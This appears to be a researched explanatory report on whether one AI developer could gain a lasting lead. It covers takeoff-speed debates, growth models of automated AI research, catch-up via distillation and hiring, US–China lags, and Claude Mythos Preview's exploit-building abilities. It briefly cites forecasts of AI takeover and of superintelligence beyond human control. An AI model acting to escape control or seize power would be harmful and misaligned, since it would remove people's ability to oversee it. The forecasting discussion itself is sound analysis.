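|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 142 (o1) | 152 (GPT-5.2) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 134 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | 132 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 22 |
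| xAI | 130 (Grok-2) | 147 (Grok 4) | 17 |
| Alibaba | 129 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 145 (Qwen3-Max) | 16 |
| Meta | 128 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 133 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 5 |

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and at the end of 2024 it was 8 points ahead of the next company. A year later it was 2 points behind Google DeepMind, though the uncertainty ranges for the two companies' best models overlap, so their order is doubtful. OpenAI's earlier lead was probably real, because its range then lay entirely above the next company's. Several of the lower scores in the table could be about ten points too high, so those companies' gains are rough estimates. Five of the six companies gained more than the old pace of about 8 points a year. Meta, the sixth, did not, and neither did the French company Mistral, which gained 7, so new methods do not spread to every company automatically.

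The record-setting models improved sharply in 2024, and for a while one company pulled ahead of its rivals. The faster pace continued after the others caught up, and it has probably increased again since October 2025.

### How fast continuous progress could be

Christiano's term "slow takeoff" has misled many readers, because doubling world output in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, describes how the feedback loop in which AI improves AI could finish very quickly without any sudden step, because the last systems before it finished would do nearly all of the research.

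Paul Christiano now thinks there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers carry on as they are, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 (Patel, 2026). By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, and which people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

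Christiano also said there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He was talking about how well people would cope, not changing his mind about whether progress would be continuous. His main short-term worry is that companies are increasingly automating AI research, which is a reason to expect progress to accelerate quickly but does not require a sudden jump. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

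Other forecasters who take the possibility seriously disagree about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Christiano's one-third estimate is for a single year, so he is much closer to Kokotajlo.

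The new forecast is hard to reconcile with the definition Christiano chose in 2018. The world economy has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled world output within a year, no complete four-year doubling would have come first, and his prediction about the economy would have failed. Yudkowsky would have been right that weaker AI need not transform the economy first, even if every index of AI capability had risen without a jump.

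## The case that AI doing AI research would widen a small lead

Even smooth AI progress can leave a rival far behind if it becomes fast enough, and AI doing AI research is the most likely cause of such a speedup. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task, and that those machines could design better ones still. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* for everything from AI doing a little of the research to AI doing all of it.

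The developer with the best model can use it for research for weeks or months before releasing it to customers, while its rivals work with weaker models. Its next model therefore arrives sooner and speeds up research a little more. Repeating this cycle can widen the lead even if each step is small and ordinary. Ord counts this among the dangers of self-improvement, because a wider gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

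### When the feedback loop accelerates

A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. Better AI makes it easier to find the next improvement, but researchers use up the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have built a growth model in which these two effects compete. It adapts a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

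dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of the AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time, t.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that stands for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is how well extra labour turns into faster progress. It is at most 1, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. At 0.5, four times as much labour only doubles the pace.
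- β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many AI researchers a developer can run. That is its computing power, C, multiplied by the quality of its software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed and λ equals β, software quality grows at a steady percentage rate. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, although the software still improves.

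In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define r as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r, which equals λ/β in the equation above, is greater than 1.

The exact value makes a big difference. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and the tenth doubling takes about three months. If β is 0.3, then r is 2 and the tenth doubling takes about four weeks. If β is 0.75, then r is 0.8 and the tenth doubling takes 15 months.

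The evidence on r is thin. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 0.8 for computer chess. An adjusted estimate for AI software as a whole is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They conclude that software improvements alone would have about a 50% chance of making progress accelerate, rising to about 75% if AI also designs better chips and about 90% if robots build the chips too. These figures exclude regulation and any other human decision to slow down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that claims of this kind rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments would be more useful than further modelling.

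*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version of the model that links several areas of research and lets economic growth pay for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and just 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth headed towards infinity within six years. Real growth would hit some limit first, but the result suggests that the loop can become very strong with little automation outside software.

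A developer could gain a lot even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would then speed up sharply at once, and r would determine only whether it sped up further or gradually slowed.

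### Three months at two speeds

Suppose two developers follow the same path on a capability index, three months apart. Each gains 15 points a year, which is close to the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, so the gap between them is 3.75 points. The leader's model then becomes good enough to quadruple the speed of the leader's research, to 60 points a year. Over the next three months the leader gains 15 points and the rival gains 3.75, so the gap grows to 15 points. The rival has then reached the level at which the leader sped up, so it speeds up too and the gap stops growing.

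The rival is still three months behind, but progress is now four times as fast, so the gap is 15 points, which equals a whole year of progress at the old pace. A government should use the gap in months to estimate how long it has before a second company reaches the same level, and the gap in points to judge how badly the leader's model would outclass everyone else's today, for example at breaking into computers.

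In this example, the lead does not grow when measured in months. To lengthen it, the leader would need another advantage, such as extra revenue to buy more chips or a reputation that attracts the best researchers.

### Why faster staff may not mean faster progress

The gap reaches 15 points only if research becomes four times as fast. The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as labour, and experiments need computing power. If AI helps a company's staff come up with ten times as many ideas, the company still can't test ten times as many on the same chips.

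Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He asks what would happen if AI helped a company as much as having every employee work four times as fast. He guesses that the speed of research on algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power unchanged, fourfold labour makes this research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But he attributes only two thirds of AI progress to such research. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. The overall speed-up is therefore

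2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

Anthropic's own conversion from productivity to progress is much less favourable. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that staff put their productivity gain at about 4×, and estimated that doubling the pace of its progress would take a gain from AI roughly ten times as large, or about 40×. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate and thinks about 5× would be enough. He understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, to imply about 8×. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, puts the figure at about 3.5×, because he applies Greenblatt's 0.55 directly and doesn't set aside a third of progress for larger training runs.

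A simple formula puts these estimates on one scale:

speed-up = (labour multiplier)^a

If a were 1, doubling labour would double progress, and if a were 0, extra labour would have no effect. The formula is only an illustration. Kwa's estimate has this form but Greenblatt's doesn't, and a single exponent is unlikely to hold for both small and very large changes.

| Estimate | Labour multiplier that doubles progress | Implied a | Speed-up from 4× labour | Labour multiplier that quadruples progress |
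|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 | About 1,600 |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 | About 64 |
| Redwood Research | About 5 | 0.40 | 1.75 | About 30 |
| Kwa | About 3.5 | 0.55 | 2.1 | About 12 |

Anthropic's and Greenblatt's figures differ modestly on the effect of a fourfold gain in labour. A three-month lead would be worth about 4.9 points on Anthropic's figures and about 6.5 on Greenblatt's, compared with 3.75 before. They differ much more on the labour needed for the fourfold speed-up in the example, which is 30 times as much on Greenblatt's figures and 1,600 times as much on Anthropic's. A 30-fold increase is imaginable if AI does nearly all the work, but needing a 1,600-fold increase would mean that labour was almost irrelevant compared with computing power. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, so his estimate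 in the last column is at the limit of that range.

He is also unsure of the exponent and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the speed-up from fourfold labour between 1.3 and 2.1. The bottom of that range matches the figure Anthropic's estimate implies, so the two sides may be closer than their headline numbers suggest.

The choice of a also affects whether the feedback loop accelerates, because a plays roughly the same role as λ in the growth model. Davidson and colleagues already allowed for scarce computing power when they estimated r at 1.2. If λ were half as large as they think, r would fall to 0.6 and the loop would slow down.

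### What the labour multiplier measures

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "productivity". Making every employee four times as fast is worth much more than hiring four times as many, because a larger staff has to divide up the work and wait for one another. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the company isn't ten times as productive, because its people still have to decide what to build and check the results.

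Anthropic's 4× figure came from a staff survey, and it is unclear which kind of productivity the employees had in mind. Greenblatt's low-confidence best guess was that AI was as valuable as making staff about 1.55 times as fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, uses a similar figure of 1.6 and gets an overall speed-up of about 1.2. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. If employees overstate their gains, the 40× that Anthropic says it would need may be inflated in the same way. The true labour multiplier would then be lower, and *a* would be higher than 0.19. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation, so outsiders can't check this.

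Kwa estimates the speedup from the amount of code produced, not from surveys. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a standard economic formula, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Raising that to the power of 0.55 implies that research goes about 1.77 times as fast.

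The obvious weakness is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than one in 2023, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job and people ask it for tools they would not have written by hand. Kwa allows for both and still thinks researchers are probably at least twice as productive, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

METR has since tried to measure progress directly, which avoids these conversions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

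If computing power is the tighter limit, a company with a slightly weaker model but many more chips could pull ahead of the developer with the best model. On Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the computing power available for experiments speeds up research on algorithms by 37%. A company without the extra chips would need staff almost 1.8 times as productive to match that.

### Limits that more chips would not remove

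Even a company with unlimited chips would have to wait for some results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of extra engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Training an AI model also involves long chains of calculations, each of which depends on the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't reduce the number of calculations that must be done in sequence.

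The other difficulty is finding different, useful work for a million AI researchers. They should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their results instantly. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

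The usual growth models don't account for this problem, because they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If the tools keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If they lag behind, an explosion in AI capability might come more slowly, or progress might settle at a faster but steady rate. Nobody has good estimates of this yet.

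Ord reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the generation time, his term for how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. This ranges from seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new kind of chip-making machine. The fast loops improve only a small part of the process, so on their own they would soon run out of gains. Ord thinks the loops that matter probably have some minimum time. He expects that progress could speed up while AI shortens these loops, continue at a fast but steady rate once they reach that minimum, and finally level off.

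The advantage from a three-month lead would change over time. On an index where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, the gap in points would widen during the speed-up, hold steady, and then close as the leader levelled off. The same lead would also span more cycles if AI shortened them. A rival three months behind has missed half of a six-month cycle, but would have missed three cycles if AI cut their length to one month.

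### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the best-known argument that one developer could gain a commanding lead without any jump. Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals.

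Kokotajlo began with military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and new designs soon made their successors obsolete too. He inferred that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. No country got that far ahead, partly because nobody can hide an industrial economy's methods for 30 years. But if technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would be worth as much, and technology companies often have leads of that length. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

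Kokotajlo argued that the leader could widen its lead even if, as one objection holds, no single project could discover more than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use everything that others publish and add its own secret discoveries, while each rival has only what is public and its own smaller stock of secrets.

Kokotajlo later decided that he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company with 100 secret ideas in a field that produces 100 a year is a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo compared two developers that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds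 behind. If most progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

The three-month example assumes that the rival has to repeat every step for itself. If all new discoveries instead became public immediately, and both developers sped up to 60 points a year together, the gap would stay at 3.75 points, which would then be worth a little over three weeks. So the same increase in speed can quadruple a lead measured in points or cut a lead measured in months by three quarters, depending on how much of the new research stays secret.

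Christiano objected that a secret project needs chips, energy and data from the rest of the economy, and has to sell something to pay for them. In a fast-growing economy, companies that trade would soon outgrow one that kept everything to itself. He thought it more plausible for a major world power to pull ahead than for a company to do so. Kokotajlo accepted part of this, but suggested that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project.

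AI companies have since found a way to sell their technology while keeping much of it secret, by charging for access to a model without revealing how they made it. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy weakens Christiano's objection, although rivals can still learn from a model's answers and from staff who change jobs.

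Kokotajlo still thought a commanding lead was possible after his correction. He guessed that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain such a lead. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate rivals might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in months, he replied that it might. In that case his original argument would regain some of its force, because a leader that keeps some discoveries secret can get further ahead in ideas even while its lead in months shrinks.

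## The case that rivals catch up quickly

Leads at the frontier of AI have usually lasted months. OpenAI's clear lead at the end of 2024, for example, was gone a year later. Discoveries spread because rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff, study its products and train on its models' answers. The richest rivals can also buy the same chips. The leader has to close every one of these routes to stay ahead. People who expect short leads therefore doubt that a company could keep a breakthrough to itself for long, even if AI did much of the company's research.

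### How discoveries spread

AI developers once learned each other's methods mainly through publication, which is how every company got the Transformer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reported that the leading developers had become reluctant to reveal even a model's architecture or the computing power behind it, and that better methods were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers still publish many of their methods, but this can help a leader as much as a follower, because richer companies read those papers too, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out.

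Meta's recovery suggests that hiring can help a developer catch up quickly. At the end of 2025 its best model was about 21 points behind Google's, or roughly 18 months of progress at the recent pace. Meta had spent that summer hiring researchers from its rivals for a new laboratory, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 in Epoch AI's data from May. The best model then on sale, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158. Hiring can't explain all of the recovery, because Meta also owns a vast number of chips, but it had plenty of chips when its models were weak.

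Researchers also learn something just from seeing a rival succeed. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that Roger Bannister broke in 1954. Once a company knows that a method exists, it can spend heavily on finding it with much less risk of wasting the money. For example, a small academic team knew only the broad outline of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but built a similar program within seven months. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the computing power.

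Rivals could catch up even faster by stealing a model. A model's parameters are a set of files, so thieves who copied them would have the whole model without paying for research or training. They would still need chips to run it, and they might not learn how to build the next one. Nobody can say how much theft has shortened leads so far, because successful thieves have good reason to hide what they took.

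Developers don't need to steal a model whose weights have been published. They can study it and train it further, so a newcomer can start a few months behind the frontier instead of from nothing. Open-weight models alone can't take anyone past the frontier, since the best of them are behind it.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the best recent test of how long a breakthrough stays exclusive. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish how it had trained the model. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and published a paper explaining its training.

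DeepSeek had copied the general idea of using reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, which OpenAI had made public. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier hints too. OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model's individual reasoning steps, and by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing work on using more computation per answer.

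DeepSeek did not have OpenAI's code, parameters or training data. It started from its own model, DeepSeek-V3, and trained it with GRPO, a method DeepSeek had invented. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. It is unclear whether DeepSeek also trained on text from OpenAI's models. Some analysts compared the words that different models overuse and found hints that it did, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence.

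Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though its figure for o1 is close to a guess. More than 80% of R1's computing power went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning training on top was cheap, yet the index score rose from 133 for DeepSeek-V3 to 142 for the version of R1 released in May 2025. A company that already had a good base model could therefore copy the breakthrough for little money. Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher, told Fast Company Middle East that he thinks the leaders' advantage is shrinking, and described how much companies now do to improve models they have already built.

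DeepSeek copied OpenAI's method sooner than it matched OpenAI's results. Cloutier and colleagues at the consultancy SemiAnalysis combined several tests of the period into one score and found that the first version of DeepSeek's R1 was about 12 points below OpenAI's o1. The May 2025 version of R1 closed that gap, eight and a half months after the release of o1-preview. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored almost five points above the new R1 on Epoch AI's index, a lead equal to about four months of progress.

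Richer rivals may have been faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, although Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025.

This is strong evidence that a major advance can spread within months, but o1 was unusually easy to copy. Anyone could buy access to it, the basic idea was public, and the extra training was cheap. A company that used a new method only inside its own laboratory would give rivals far fewer clues. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than the gap between release dates.

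### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a rival copy some of the stronger model's ability without knowing how its developer produced it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. If each contained about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 100 billion tokens.

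Distillation can work with much less data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models using about 4 billion tokens. On AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and the largest of the distilled models scored 72.6%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%, so a student model can be too small to acquire the teacher's abilities.

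Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold. The savings are largest on narrow skills, and distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. A follower also has to do some reinforcement learning of its own for its model to reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation mainly helps a company get close to the leader, and doesn't help it find something the leader doesn't have.

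### Know-how or computing power

Leads would last longer if they came from secrets that rivals could not copy or buy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to measure how much such secrets matter. The study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and records each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and the computing power used to train it. It splits the differences in scores into four parts: computing power, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own know-how, and whatever was peculiar to the individual model.

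Across all the models, computing power explained 32% of the differences in performance. Company know-how explained between 14% and 18%, depending on whether the analysis covered all developers or only the major ones. Almost half of the variation in the full sample was specific to individual models. Even within one company, some models turned computing power into performance about 40 times more efficiently than others, so companies don't apply their know-how evenly.

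Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to computing power, far more than to know-how. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power than its rivals. Know-how mostly helped companies make small models efficiently. The researchers estimate that Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient.

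The frontier result relies on a weak model as its starting point. Mertens and colleagues take Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best model of the first year and compare it with GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much computing power. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Llama 2, and Epoch AI scores GPT-4 about 13 points higher. If the comparison started from GPT-4, the increase would be less than 200-fold, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used to train it. That is still far more than the 7.5-fold gain in efficiency that the whole field shared, so computing power probably remains the main factor, but by a smaller margin.

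The study also provides little evidence about the companies that matter most here. It includes so few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that these companies' estimated know-how could easily be zero or very large, and it relies on outside guesses about the training of many proprietary models. Its main analysis leaves out reasoning models, the largest recent advance in method. When the researchers added ten of them as a check, computing power became somewhat less important at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

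If the main result is right, it explains why the leading American companies stay so close together. They have similar budgets, hire from the same pool of people, and buy chips from Nvidia or have their own designs made by the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. None of them can easily get ten times as much computing power as the others. They also release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues count a new one from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the latest period, compared with every 120 days in the previous one.

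### How long the lags are

The best measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, and Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily, because Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method gives a shorter lag because it counts two models as level if their scores are too uncertain to separate them. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

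The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, runs its own tests, which it chose before seeing the results and which include some with unpublished questions. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The tests DeepSeek chose had put its model level with models only two months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity alone, and another Epoch AI comparison covers the United States and China from 2023 to about the end of 2025.

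| Comparison | Date | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models | June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
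| GLM-5.3 behind closed models, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The longer estimates are more trustworthy, because developers can train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and by four to six months on nine public ones.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and US models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. Such figures can't be converted into months, and they shrink automatically as the best models approach full marks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems where GPT-5.5 scored 100%.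 On a private programming test, they scored 44% and 78% respectively.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, illustrates the same problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, and took this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested its cyber skills directly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's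 software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that in each new era of AI, open-weight models take half as long to catch up as in the one before. In their latest figure, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, compared with eight and a half months for reasoning models. However, there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which model begins each one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, from three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in early 2026. A lag of roughly half a year, with no firm trend, fits these results best.

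### What could make leads longer

All of these figures start from the day a company releases a model. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, which is longer than most of the lags in the table. A company that kept its best model private could be much further ahead than outsiders thought. Rivals could not test or distil that model, though they could still hire people who had worked on it.

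Blocks on distillation may already be slowing Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter measures against distillation, together with new American limits on overseas data centres, were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Both changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which matters more.

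Unequal computing power is probably the larger obstacle for China. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. If the leaders' computing power grows fivefold a year, a company with a tenth as much has what the leaders had about 17 months earlier. Chinese models have been only about seven months behind, so copying and efficient methods may have made up much of the difference.

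China's own chips can't yet close this gap. Huawei has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this was about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the whole gap, since Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, but figures for chip production also suggest that China is behind.

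AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times between those years. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's total output will be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI also expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because Chinese chips come with less reliable software.

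Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With 12 months between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add about three months to its typical lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, which is unlikely with fewer chips.

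A follower's lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This measure would be slow to reflect a loss of chips. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 distinguishes it from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A follower that has just lost most of its chips may be seven months behind by the first measure and well over a year behind by the second.

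Chip shortages and blocks on distillation mostly affect Chinese companies. They would do little to widen the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have plenty of chips and can hire one another's staff. To get far ahead, one of them would probably need a secret that didn't leak when staff left, a strong model kept for internal use, or AI that sped up the company's research before the others had anything similar.

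## Claude Mythos as a test of whether one developer can jump ahead

In early 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much stronger than any it had sold, and the company decided not to put it on general sale. Staff began using a first version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Outside testers then measured its capabilities, and OpenAI released a competing model the same month, so the case offers unusually good evidence of how far one developer can jump ahead and how long its lead lasts.

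### The announcement and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strong across the board but strikingly good at computer security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

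An attacker needs both a flaw in a program and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take it over. Anthropic worried most about Mythos's ability to develop exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine the blocks into a complete one, and gives this as a main reason for the limited release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the company to hold Mythos back (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

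Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair their software, through a programme named Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and its terms allowed the partners to use the model only for security work. Google therefore had access to the strongest model from one of its main rivals, but was not allowed to use it to build its own models.

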